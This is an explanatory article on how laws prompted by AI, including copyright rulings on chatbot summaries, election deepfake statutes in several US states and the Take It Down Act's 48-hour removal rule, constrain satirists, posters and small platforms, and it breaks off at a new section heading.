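# Laws aimed at AI that constrain ordinary human activity

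## How a law about AI comes to bind people

Legislatures have passed new laws in response to artificial intelligence, and courts have interpreted old ones in new ways. Some of these laws and rulings also apply to things people do without AI. For example, according to Loeb & Loeb's note *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), the federal judge Sidney Stein ruled in October 2025 that authors could pursue a claim that ChatGPT's summaries of their novels infringe copyright, but he did not decide whether the summaries were fair use. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag, quoted in Techdirt's *Book Reports Potentially Copyright Infringing, Thanks To Court Attacks On LLMs*, objected that the same reasoning would cover thousands of Wikipedia entries.

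Spillover is the effect of a law prompted by AI on people or acts that lawmakers did not mean to reach. Those people include satirists, reviewers, archivists, anonymous posters and small publishers. The large number of AI bills means spillover can happen in many places. In *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China*, the R Street Institute, a think tank critical of this legislation, counts more than 1,200 AI-related bills introduced in the United States in 2025, of which 145 became law, and close to 1,700 proposals in 2026. The institute concedes that many of them are narrow.

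### Wording, cost and precedent

The simplest way for a law about AI to bind people is for its text to cover human acts. Laws against deepfakes can do this. A deepfake is a realistic image, audio recording or video, made or altered by software, that shows someone doing or saying something they did not. Drafters define the term broadly because a definition limited to one kind of software would miss the same fake made with another. North Dakota's HB 1320 would have made it a misdemeanour to produce, possess or share a deepfake without the consent of the person shown. It is one of the bills in *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group that opposed it. The bill's definition included deceptive "digitally-altered" photographs and recordings as well as AI-made ones, so someone who spliced two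 photographs in an ordinary image editor could have committed a crime, and so could a friend who kept a copy. The bill failed. FIRE also reads a Vermont election bill as exposing people to liability for merely reposting a viral meme of a candidate.

A law that on paper applies only to machines can also burden people, because someone has to determine which words came from a machine. *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?* (Branum, 2026) examines one such case. Some legal scholars hold that chatbot output is not "speech" under the US Constitution, which would leave legislatures much freer to regulate it. If courts agreed, only human posts would keep their protection, and platforms would have to tell them from machine posts across millions of items, often from the text alone. Text classifiers can't do this reliably. OpenAI withdrew its own in 2023 because of low accuracy,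 and researchers have found that detectors disproportionately misjudge non-native writers of English. Technical records of a file's history can show that an AI tool was used on it, but not whether a person endorses the result.

Branum expects institutions that can't tell who wrote a text to check instead whether a real person is present, by asking users for documents or a body scan. These checks would still not establish authorship, since a verified person can paste in text that a model produced. This is a prediction about a rule that no court has adopted, but legislatures are already considering smaller versions of the same burden. FIRE describes chatbot bills that would require age or identity checks, openly or in practice, before anyone could use the service.

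Precedent is the slowest route, but it may bind the most people. When a court changes a general doctrine to deal with AI, the changed doctrine applies to everyone. *Unsettled Law* (Atkinson and Morrison, 2024) traces an older example. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced software terms that a buyer could see only after paying for a CD-ROM and removing the shrinkwrap. That decision led to the present law of website terms, including terms linked in a page's footer that apply to anyone who uses the site.

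The ChatGPT summaries ruling could spread in a similar way, because the copyright test compares two texts regardless of who or what wrote the second. It has not spread so far. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and the case is unfinished. MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026) reports that the company argued in September that its summaries are no different from those anyone can read free online.

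### Four questions for any rule

How much an AI law is likely to constrain ordinary human activity depends on what triggers it, what it requires, who is liable for mistakes, and who can afford to comply. A 2023 Texas statute, H.B. 1181, was not written for AI, but it is a useful example because the Supreme Court examined it in detail in an opinion published by FindLaw.

The law covers commercial websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. It requires them to check visitors' ages, using government identification or transactional data. Honest mistakes are not penalized, but a knowing violation can bring penalties of up to $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if minors get in. A site faces no penalty for wrongly turning away an adult, who just loses access, so an operator who worries about being accused of a knowing violation still has some reason to err toward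 refusing access. Rules about AI content often similarly penalize leaving something up but not taking it down.

A law may cover people who cannot afford to comply with it. When the Supreme Court struck down a federal law on indecent online material in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), it credited evidence that age checks were not economically feasible for most noncommercial speakers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025). Texas's age-verification law avoided part of that problem by covering only commercial entities. Critics of AI laws raise the same concern about compliance costs. The Cato Institute predicts that a bill against unauthorised digital replicas (realistic computer-made imitations of a particular person's voice or appearance) would hit open-source projects and smaller companies hardest, since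 they are least able to absorb the legal costs. Established firms can more easily spread such costs over a large business.

### What the First Amendment allows

Most American disputes about spillover concern the First Amendment, which bars government from "abridging the freedom of speech". Courts first ask whether a restriction is content-based, meaning that it applies because of the subject or message of the speech. A ban on false videos of candidates is content-based, while a ban on loudspeakers after midnight is content-neutral. Content-based laws normally face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and few laws pass. Content-neutral laws face intermediate scrutiny, which requires that the law serve an important interest and not be substantially broader than necessary. A statute with neutral wording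 can still face strict scrutiny. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* notes that strict scrutiny typically also applies to a legal claim that a court cannot decide without looking at what was said.

A few kinds of speech fall outside this protection, including fraud, defamation, obscenity, incitement and true threats. Speech does not lose protection merely because it is false, which matters a great deal for deepfakes. In the leading case, Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water district board, falsely introduced himself at a 2007 meeting as a retired marine who held the Congressional Medal of Honor. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act of 2005, which made lying about having the medal a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

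The Supreme Court struck down the Stolen Valor Act by six votes to three. Kennedy (2012), in *United States v. Alvarez*, wrote for four of the six. The government had cited older opinions that called false statements worthless, and Kennedy answered that those cases all involved some further legal harm, such as a damaged reputation or money taken by fraud. The Act required nothing beyond the lie. It applied to a lie told to anyone, anywhere, even in a whisper at home, whether or not the liar gained by it. The government also could not show that such lies lower the public's regard for medals, or explain why public ridicule, which Alvarez had received in quantity, and a searchable database of recipients would not be enough.

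Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, reached the same result under intermediate scrutiny. He thought a narrower statute might survive, such as one requiring proof of specific harm. Congress narrowed the law in 2013 with a new Act that punishes lies about military service told to obtain money, property or other tangible benefits, according to David Hudson's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Alvarez (2012)*. A legislature that wants to ban deepfakes faces much the same problem as Congress did. A video does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is proven false, so the statute needs some further element, such as fraud or injury to reputation.

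Two more doctrines determine who can challenge a law and when. Under the overbreadth doctrine, a law is invalid if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech relative to its legitimate reach. This doctrine is the closest to spillover, because a challenger can rely on the law's effects on other people. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) cite *Reno* as the case in which the Court showed that even a well-meant internet law can be struck down for being too broad. A facial challenge is a challenge to the law as written rather than to one use of it. Challengers can bring one before the state has punished anybody, so judges often have to assess spillover that has not yet occurred.

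The Texas age-check law survived a facial challenge from a trade association for the pornography industry in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). The majority accepted that the law burdens adults who have a right to see the material. It applied intermediate scrutiny because it treated that burden as incidental to regulating minors' access to material they have no right to see. Justice Kagan, dissenting, considered the law a direct regulation of speech.

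It is unclear how far the reasoning extends. The Congressional Research Service says it could apply only to sexual material and minors, or to any law aimed at unprotected speech. Branum fears that under the wider reading, if machine output has no protection, a state could make every user of a social network prove they are human and call that a merely incidental burden. That argument would make the burdens of complying with a law much harder to challenge in court than overbroad wording.

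Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives platforms a separate protection by barring courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what someone else posted. It has never covered copyright, but for most other claims it lets a host carry a post without first working out whether the post is lawful. No court has decided whether it covers text that a chatbot generates. If Congress or the courts withdraw the protection for AI-generated material, hosts will want to know which posts are machine-made, and people will again have to show that theirs are not.

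### What copyright leaves free

Copyright protects the particular expression of an idea but not the idea itself. Anyone may write about a boy and girl from opposing factions who meet, fall in love and both die, but copyright does extend to *West Side Story*, which is a specific expression of that idea. Judge Colleen McMahon applied this distinction in a lawsuit over two fantasy romance series, after reading more than 6,000 pages, according to the SDNY Blog. She found the series not substantially similar, meaning that the later one had not taken enough protected expression from the earlier to infringe. A detailed plot summary is harder to classify because it may use none of the author's sentences but still follows a particular sequence of events and characters that the author invented.

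If a court finds substantial similarity, fair use may still permit the copying. Diab (2026), in *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries*, goes through the four factors: the purpose of the use, especially whether it transforms the original or replaces it; the nature of the original; how much was copied; and the effect on the market for the original. The last usually matters most. The outcome depends heavily on the facts, and fair use is a defence, so a copier may have to argue it after being sued. Techdirt puts the cost of getting a ruling at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. OpenAI can afford that, but someone who runs a website of book summaries as a hobby probably can't, and may take the summaries down after receiving a lawyer's letter, even if a court would have allowed them.

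### Evidence of speech that never appeared

When a law deters people from speaking, lawyers call it a chilling effect. It is hard to measure because a person who decides against posting something leaves no record of the decision. In *Alvarez*, Kennedy wrote that the mere possibility of such prosecutions would chill speech. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, pointed out that Alvarez's own lawyer had conceded that the Act would deter no truthful speech. The government had no data on harm to the medals either. Because so little had been measured on either side, it mattered greatly that the government bore the burden of proof.

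Occasionally someone is publicly deterred. Sag stopped comparing the ChatGPT and Wikipedia summaries of *A Game of Thrones*, remarking that further detail might make him an infringer too. He was at least half joking and had already published most of the comparison.

The evidence is usually indirect: a platform removes a post, a company withdraws a feature or blocks it in one state, or a court makes a finding. Removals are events that people can count, but they can't tell from the count alone how many were mistakes. A court's finding that a law probably restricts too much speech is a forecast, but it deserves more weight than a critic's forecast because the other side has had the chance to contest it. FIRE reports that a federal court made such a finding when it blocked a California statute on election deepfakes after a satirist sued. Branum's account of users proving that they are human and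 FIRE's reading of the Vermont bill are critics' predictions, which may well be right but are weaker evidence.

Every rule has some spillover, so even well-documented spillover does not show that a law is bad. Defamation law leads careful editors to drop true stories that they could not prove in court. The Supreme Court responded in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) by keeping the law but limiting it. A public official can recover damages only for a falsehood that the speaker knew was false or published with reckless disregard for the truth. The *Paxton* majority went further in the state's favour, upholding the Texas age checks even assuming that filtering software on children's devices might work as well or better, with less trouble for adults.

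## Election deepfake laws and political satire

Election deepfake laws restrict false images, recordings and videos of candidates in the months before a vote. Satirists have challenged several of these laws because political parodies are often realistic videos of politicians saying things they never said, which is close to what the laws forbid. Federal judges have ruled against laws in California and Hawaii and partly blocked one in Montana, while Minnesota can still enforce its own. California's AB 2839, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024, is a law about AI, but its text also covers people who have never used an AI tool.

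### Who and what AB 2839 covers

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (2024) forbids anyone to knowingly distribute "materially deceptive content" that shows a candidate doing or saying something they did not, if the content is reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning. The bill has similar bans to protect elected officials and the people who run elections. It also bans false pictures of voting machines, ballots or polling places that are likely to undermine confidence in a result.

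The definition of materially deceptive content covers audio or visual media that someone has "intentionally digitally created or modified" so that a reasonable person would wrongly take it for a genuine record of what it shows. It does not mention AI, so it includes deepfakes but also a hand-spliced photograph of a candidate shaking hands with a gangster, or a recorded speech from which someone has cut the word "not". A meme counts if it could pass for a real photo or clip. A candidate's head pasted onto a cartoon animal probably doesn't, since nobody would think it was real. The statute exempts minor edits that don't change the meaning, such as brightening a picture or removing background noise.

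AB 2839 also applies beyond paid advertising to any public communication about a candidate, a ballot measure or voting, online or in print, including flyers and posts on personal accounts.

A person violates AB 2839 only if they act with malice, which the statute defines as knowing that the content is false or showing reckless disregard for whether it is true. This is essentially the *Sullivan* test from defamation law, which protects a reporter who gets a story wrong in good faith. Common Cause, a campaign group that defends the law, cites the malice requirement in arguing that only bad actors have anything to worry about, but the requirement doesn't protect a satirist, who knows the video is false because they made it up.

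The ban applies for 120 days before any election in California and continues for 60 days afterwards for content about elections officials and voting equipment. In a year with a June primary and a November general election, the pre-election periods alone cover about 240 days, not counting local or special elections. California already had a narrower law, which applied for 60 days and allowed deceptive media of a candidate if it carried a disclosure.

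AB 2839 allows lawsuits by candidates, campaign committees, elections officials and any "recipient", which means anyone who sees or hears the content. They can seek damages or a court order against further distribution, and they can sue people who reposted the material as well as whoever first distributed it. The plaintiff has to prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. In a suit for damages, the winning side collects attorney's fees, but in a suit for a court order, only a winning plaintiff does. Online platforms face no liability, and broadcasters and websites owe no damages for content they did not create, so the risk falls mainly on the person who posted it.

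Satirists can avoid liability by adding a label, an exemption known as a safe harbour. For a video, the label must read "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". It must stay on screen throughout, in text at least as large as any other text shown. An audio recording must include a spoken label at the beginning and end, and every two minutes in between if the recording is long. Anyone who knowingly reposts the satire without its label also breaks the law.

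News organisations can publish deceptive content if they make clear that it isn't authentic. Candidates can publish deceptive content about themselves if they add a label, which leaves out the mention of satire. The statute has no label for a critic who makes a damaging, non-satirical fake of a candidate's speech.

### The Harris parody

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign advertisement for Vice President Kamala Harris. An AI imitation of her voice narrated it and called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video as parody, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, an account by his lawyers. California Governor Gavin Newsom soon denounced the video on X and supported banning such material.

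Members of the California Legislature introduced AB 2839 on February 15, more than five months before Kohls posted his parody video. The video made the bill the subject of a dispute about satire. Kohls's lawyers say that the bill once exempted satire and parody, and that legislators replaced the exemption with the label requirement in coordination with Newsom's office. The final text does have a label requirement rather than an exemption, but this is only one side's account of the drafting.

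Newsom signed the bill on September 17, seven weeks before the general election, and it took effect immediately. Kohls's lawyers sued within minutes. On October 2 Judge John Mendez blocked the law while the case continued, finding it probably unconstitutional. The law had been in force for fifteen days, so there is very little evidence of how candidates and viewers would have used their new right to sue. The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, and the humorist Kelly Chang Rickert later joined the case.

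### Why the court ruled against AB 2839

Mendez issued his final ruling in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California on August 29, 2025. He held that AB 2839 was content-based because it applied only to speech about candidates and elections. He also held that it discriminated by viewpoint, because it could prohibit a fake video that damaged a candidate but not one that made the same candidate look heroic. Both sides agreed that the law had to pass at least strict scrutiny.

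California argued that the law resembled the rules on defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment permits. Mendez thought it went well beyond them. Only the person harmed by a lie can sue for defamation, but AB 2839 let any viewer sue over harm that was merely likely. Fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and was harmed as a result. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, in a brief supporting California, compared the law to bans on impersonating officials but conceded that it "sweeps more broadly". After *Alvarez*, legislatures needed some element beyond falsity. California chose likely damage to a candidate's reputation or prospects, which Mendez considered too speculative.

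He accepted that the state has a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. The law failed because California had not shown that less restrictive measures wouldn't work. People whose reputations suffer can already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement. The legislature could have limited the ban to lies about when, where and how to vote, or to falsehoods that actually intimidate voters or interfere with voting. It could also have allowed only injured candidates to sue, funded public education about AI, or encouraged fact-checking.

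Mendez also found the law too vague, because whether a video hurts a candidate depends on who watches it. For example, he said, an AI-made satire in which a candidate calls for open borders might put off some voters but please the candidate's supporters. California had argued earlier in the case that a voter could have taken the Harris parody for real, but when the court asked the state's lawyer whether the parody broke the law, the lawyer took no position. Kohls could hardly have known before posting whether the video was legal if the state's own lawyer couldn't say.

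California also argued that satirists only had to add a label. But Mendez found that the size rule would often make the label fill the whole screen, and he wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". The state suggested that he strike only the size rule. He refused because, with the main ban gone, the law would then require labels on jokes but not on serious attempts to deceive.

Kohls had voluntarily labelled the Harris video as parody, so he evidently didn't think a label of some kind ruined it. A law requiring a modest label on all deceptive election media would be harder to attack on the grounds that the label was too big or unfair to satirists. It would still face a serious obstacle, since Mendez held that a law compelling disclosure in noncommercial speech has to pass strict scrutiny.

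Judge Mendez's order bars California's attorney general and secretary of state, and people acting with them, from enforcing AB 2839 against the named plaintiffs. Other satirists can cite the opinion, but the order doesn't cover them, and nothing in it expressly stops an unconnected candidate or viewer from suing. A judge hearing such a suit might well find Mendez's opinion persuasive but would not have to follow it.

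### The case for the laws

Supporters of these laws worry most about a fake that appears too late for anyone to correct. The legislative findings in AB 2839 describe a false image of a candidate accepting a bribe, a fake video of an elections official saying voting machines are insecure, and a robocall in the governor's voice telling millions of people their polling place has moved. Similar robocalls had already reached voters before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, urging them in what sounded like President Biden's voice not to go to the polls. When Newsom signed the bill, the California Governor's Office (2024) stressed that fewer than 50 days remained before the general election.

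California's expert witness told the court that political deepfakes can change how people vote, confuse some into not voting, and weaken trust in the outcome. The expert called this kind of misinformation "sticky" and said it spreads too quickly for governments to counteract. A defamation suit does little about a video released the weekend before an election, because the vote will be over long before the trial. Some supporters of these laws think deepfakes also harm the person shown, even if the vote is unaffected. The Montana Legislature's *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications* compares a deepfake to forcing someone to say or do something on video.

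These are good reasons for having some law, but not all of them support one as broad as AB 2839. A narrower ban on lies about voting procedures and on interference with voters could cover the New Hampshire robocalls and the false claim that a polling place had moved. The fake bribe is much harder to deal with because it contains no lie about how to vote, it could decide a close race, and most of the remedies Mendez listed would arrive after polling day. His suggestion that only an injured candidate should be able to sue comes closest to addressing this problem, particularly if courts heard such cases quickly, as AB 2839 required.

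The evidence on counter-speech was thin. The satirists' expert cited Community Notes, X's system for crowdsourcing corrections to posts, and the chatbot Grok as scalable solutions that people are already adopting. Adoption doesn't show that corrections reach voters before they vote. But strict scrutiny puts the burden of proof on the state, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found no substantial evidence from California that such alternatives would fail. A state with better data on how quickly corrections reach people and how many minds they change would have a stronger case on this point.

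### The platform law and Section 230

On the same day, Newsom signed a second law, AB 2655, which applied to large online platforms. An early analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes a version of the bill that required platforms to block deceptive election content during certain periods, label some other content as fake, and give users a way to report it. This was partly a notice and takedown rule, which requires a platform to remove material after someone reports it, usually within a deadline. X Corp., which owns X, challenged the law alongside Kohls and the Babylon Bee.

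Mendez ruled for the challengers on August 5, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). He held that Section 230's protection for platforms overrides the state law, so Congress could undo the ruling by amending Section 230. The ruling doesn't settle whether the First Amendment would let a state order platforms to remove election deepfakes. While it stands, a state that wants to act against these deepfakes has more reason to pursue the individuals who post them, as AB 2839 does.

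California appealed to the Ninth Circuit (No. 25-6138) on September 19, 2025, and filed its opening brief in January 2026. The challengers answered in March. Their lawyers say the answer defends the Section 230 ruling and also argues that AB 2655 violates the First Amendment and would lead platforms such as Rumble to remove too much. Critics can only predict that effect, because California agreed not to enforce the law and nobody has been able to count mistaken removals under it. Liberty Legal Foundation (2026) filed a supporting brief, and Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute lists the case as open. If the appeals judges agree with Mendez about Section 230, they will not need to decide the free-speech question.

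### Hawaii, Montana and Minnesota

Hawaii's Act 191 of 2024 made it a crime to recklessly distribute a deceptive election "advertisement". The term covered almost any communication for or against a candidate, except items such as bumper stickers, and the deception could involve AI or simply "digital technology". The ban ran from the first working day of February in each even-numbered year until the general election, about nine months later. A first offence was a petty misdemeanour. The law exempted labelled material if the label's lettering was at least as large as any other text, and anyone who altered existing footage also had to cite the original.

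The Babylon Bee challenged the law with Dawn O'Brien, who posts about politics to roughly 7,500 Facebook followers. She wanted to publish AI images of Governor Josh Green holding signs with slogans such as "Free speech is cancelled". She told the court that she would not publish them because she was unwilling to add the disclaimer or risk prosecution. Her account is unusually specific evidence of a chilling effect, though she needed to show an injury in order to sue.

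To bring the case, the satirists had to show that Act 191 might apply to them, which meant showing that their jokes could fool people. The Babylon Bee offered evidence that readers had mistaken its stories for real news and that fact-checkers had examined them. Hawaii replied that no reasonable viewer would believe self-described satire. Each side's argument could hurt the rest of its case, because the state has more reason to regulate satire the more often it deceives people. Judge Shanlyn Park agreed with the satirists. The Act had no exception for satire, and the state had never promised not to enforce it against them. Candidates and voters' groups could also sue for a court order by showing only that injury or deception was likely.

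Park issued her decision, *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2026), on January 30, three days before the ban would have resumed. She found that Act 191 discriminated by content and by speaker, applied strict scrutiny and held the law unconstitutional. Calvert (2026) reports in *Regulating Political Deepfakes* that she permanently barred its enforcement, and he welcomes the decision as an important victory for satirical commentary. Like the August 2025 ruling on AB 2839, Park's ruling is a trial court's final decision on the First Amendment question.

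Montana's SB 25, passed in 2025, is milder. It "just requires disclosure", as its main sponsor, state senator Janet Ellis, says in KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court*. In practice, the rule covers negative advertisements. It applies within 60 days of an election to AI-generated content that depicts a candidate or party with intent to injure their reputation or otherwise deceive a voter, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026).

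Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, used his political committee to send mailers attacking three candidates. Some showed real photographs of two of them, Jennifer Carlson and Eric Albus, with pride flags and buttons added digitally, as Kiowa County Press' *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law* reports. Another depicted a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a gas pump, to criticise support for a higher fuel tax, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026). The institute represents Bartel as well as Kohls. The candidates filed complaints with Montana's Commissioner of Political Practices.

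The complaints stayed open for months during an election year. Just before a court hearing in August 2026, the commissioner said that he would dismiss them. In Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*, Bartel's lawyers describe this as an admission and suspect that the state was trying to avoid a ruling. Whatever the motive, three politicians had kept a critic under legal threat with a law that, by the lawyers' account, didn't apply to him. Among the American cases, this is the best-documented instance of an election deepfake law being used against satire, and the complaints had an effect even without a penalty. It is less clear whether this counts as spillover, because Ellis complained that the mailers added LGBTQ symbols to real images, and a disclosure on them may be just what she wanted from the law.

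On September 16, 2026, Judge Susan Watters issued a preliminary ruling that SB 25 likely violates the First Amendment and barred Montana from enforcing it against Bartel and his committee. The order protects their AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 election, according to Lutey (2026) in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, but it does not protect other campaigns in the state. Voters may also see more unlabelled AI material, a drawback that Ambarian (2026) points out in *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*. Still, the case weakens the argument that a law requiring only a label does not harm satirists.

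In 2023, Minnesota criminalized deepfakes meant to influence elections. Kohls and a Republican state representative, Mary Franson, challenged the law in September 2024. On February 9, 2026, the Eighth Circuit upheld a decision not to suspend the law for Franson, because she had waited 16 months after it passed to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The judges took the delay as a sign that her request wasn't urgent. Minnesota can therefore keep enforcing the ban, but because the ruling on her request was about timing, it does not show that the ban is constitutional. X Corp. has also sued over the Minnesota law, and the Babylon Bee sued over New Mexico's in August 2026.

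South Korea's law restricts satirists more than California's statute does. Since January 2024, it has banned deepfakes in election campaigning, even labelled ones, for the 90 days before a vote.

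## Intimate-image laws, fast takedowns and bans on tools

The harm from fake sexual images is much easier to document than the harms election deepfake laws guard against, such as votes changed by a fake video. In February 2026, three women told a Minnesota House committee about a man who had used AI to make pornography from ordinary photographs of them and dozens of others. Jessica Guistolise had trusted him for over 20 years, and he had taken a family photo from her private Facebook account. Molly Kelly was six months pregnant when she found out, and she stopped going to work because she didn't know where the images were. Megan Hurley, who had never taken a nude photograph of herself, missed two months of work and went into debt, partly because she was helping to identify and notify the other women.

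The Minnesota Attorney General's Office quotes this testimony in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). It adds that boys in several states have run photos of classmates through "nudify" apps, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a realistic nude, and shared the results at school. By June 2025, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children had received more than 440,000 reports of child sexual abuse material made with generative AI. The state also cites an estimate that Grok, the AI system made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days after it gained a new editing feature, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI is suing Minnesota but accepts that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nudes of real people without their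 consent.

In 2025, Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which requires websites to quickly remove intimate images posted without consent. Minnesota went further in 2026 and banned tools for making them. Hardly anyone defends the abuse, so the dispute is about how these laws affect other people, such as those who post lawful nude images, run small forums or edit pictures of themselves.

### What the Take It Down Act requires

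U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) became law on May 19, 2025. One part makes it a crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent, whether the image is real or a realistic fake. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if a minor. In cases about adults, prosecutors must prove that the publisher intended or caused harm, that the victim had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The Act has exceptions for medicine, education and law enforcement. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that the highest courts of six states have upheld laws with some of the same limits.

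The other part of the Act is a notice and takedown rule, which has applied since May 19, 2026. It covers websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host material from users. Email and broadband providers are exempt, as are sites that mostly publish content they select themselves and only allow comments on it. Small sites are not exempt, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces the rule, can act against nonprofits as well as businesses. A photo forum run by one volunteer therefore has the same deadline as Instagram. Some businesses can't easily tell whether the Act covers them. The National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026) gives the example of a fitness app with a forum where members share workout photos.

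The person shown in an image can ask for its removal, or can authorise someone else to ask. The request must be in writing and include:

- a signature, which can be electronic;
- enough information for the platform to find the image;
- a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any information that would help the platform check;
- contact details.

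The Act does not require proof of identity or a sworn statement. The FTC also tells platforms to consider how people without an account can easily submit requests, which makes sense because a victim may never have used the site where the image appeared.

Once a platform receives a valid request, it must remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. In the same period, it must make reasonable efforts to find and remove any known identical copies. The FTC suggests hashing, which gives each image a digital fingerprint so that software can recognise it if someone uploads it again. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide for platforms, says it is still unclear what counts as "reasonable efforts". A platform that fails to reasonably comply can face a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation.

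The removal rule covers more images than the criminal offence does. The Act doesn't make it a crime to publish a photograph of guards abusing naked prisoners, because the photograph is a matter of public concern. The removal rule has no such exception. If an identifiable prisoner asks a social network to remove the photograph, the network has 48 hours to do so. Many people would sympathise with the prisoner, but the photograph may also be important evidence of what the guards did. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposed the bill, worries that people acting in bad faith will use the broad rule against lawful speech, and predicts that some of the images they target may not even be sexual.

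Under the Act, the person who posted an image cannot file a counter-notice, which is a formal way to dispute a removal and get the image restored. The Act doesn't require the platform to tell the poster about the request, and it sets no penalty for a false report. The takedown system in US copyright law has both a counter-notice and damages for knowingly false claims. Congress may have left out a counter-notice because abusers could use it to put images of their victims back online, but that doesn't explain the lack of a penalty for knowingly lying in a request. The NO FAKES bill on digital replicas would also use notice and takedown.

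A safe harbour protects platforms from liability for removing material in good faith, even if it turns out to be lawful, as long as the facts made it apparent that someone had published it unlawfully. A platform that removes everything without looking might not qualify, but users can rarely sue a platform for deleting a post anyway, because its terms of service usually allow it to. A platform that decides in good faith to keep an image has no similar protection, although it could argue that it had reasonably complied.

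It is unclear whether the removal rule covers deepfakes. The criminal part of the Act treats "digital forgeries" separately from authentic images, while the removal part mentions only "intimate visual depictions". The Congressional Research Service thinks a court could read this either way, but the FTC tells platforms that the rule covers both authentic images and deepfakes. The Act also doesn't explain how the rule fits with Section 230, which a platform could try to use as a defence against the FTC.

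### Why a platform might remove too much

Critics argue that these incentives will lead platforms to remove lawful images. To illustrate how strong the incentive could be, suppose that wrongly refusing a valid request carries a 1% chance of the full $53,088 penalty, and that wrongly removing a lawful image costs the platform $5 in complaints and lost business. The 1% and $5 figures are invented.

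If *p* is the chance that a report is valid, refusing the request costs the platform an average of *p* × 1% × $53,088, or about $531 × *p*. Removing the image costs an average of $5 × (1 − *p*), which is cheaper when *p* is above about 0.93%. If 1% of reports were valid, a platform that cared only about cost would delete 99 lawful images for every unlawful one.

The platform could instead have a moderator check each report, but even a perfect check would save it less than $5, too little to justify a long review. Moderators would often need a long review, because a consensual nude and a stolen one can look identical.

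The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the chance of a penalty were 0.1%, removal would be cheaper only when a report had at least an 8.6% chance of being valid. If the chance of a penalty stayed at 1% but a wrongful removal cost $500, the threshold would be about 48%. A site that earns its income from consensual adult images might face a cost like that, since removals would drive away the people who supply them. A nude photo is worth very little to a general social network. A penalty for false reports would help by making reports more reliable, and a counter-notice by making wrongful removals more expensive to ignore.

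### Enforcement and the missing evidence

The FTC (2026) wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, Reddit, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline for the removal rule. It began enforcing the rule on May 19, 2026, and opened a website where people can report platforms that ignore requests. The next day, according to Orrick, it sent warning letters to a dozen unnamed companies without formally deciding that any of them had broken the law. The FTC's template warning letter to nudify services treats them as covered platforms that must also accept removal requests. Federal prosecutors in New York announced two arrests under the Act. In September, the FTC again asked the public for complaints in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

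There appears to be no published evidence yet of over-removal or abusive requests under the Act. The fears about satire, journalism and art are still predictions, and no court has found them likely. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, though, because the Act does not require platforms to publish figures, and people whose images disappear may never learn why. The FTC's website collects complaints about images that stayed up, so those complaints won't show how many were removed by mistake. In June 2026, Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* predicted that the system could help victims, be "wildly abused, or both", and urged companies to add takedown figures to their transparency reports.

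That article also explains that a system based on requests may be hard to avoid, because a platform usually can't tell from an image whether the person shown agreed to its publication, while that person knows. But this means victims have to find and report the images themselves. Since the Act requires platforms to remove only identical copies of a reported image, someone who uses AI to generate 50 different fakes can force the victim to send 50 reports.

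### What happened on deepfake forums

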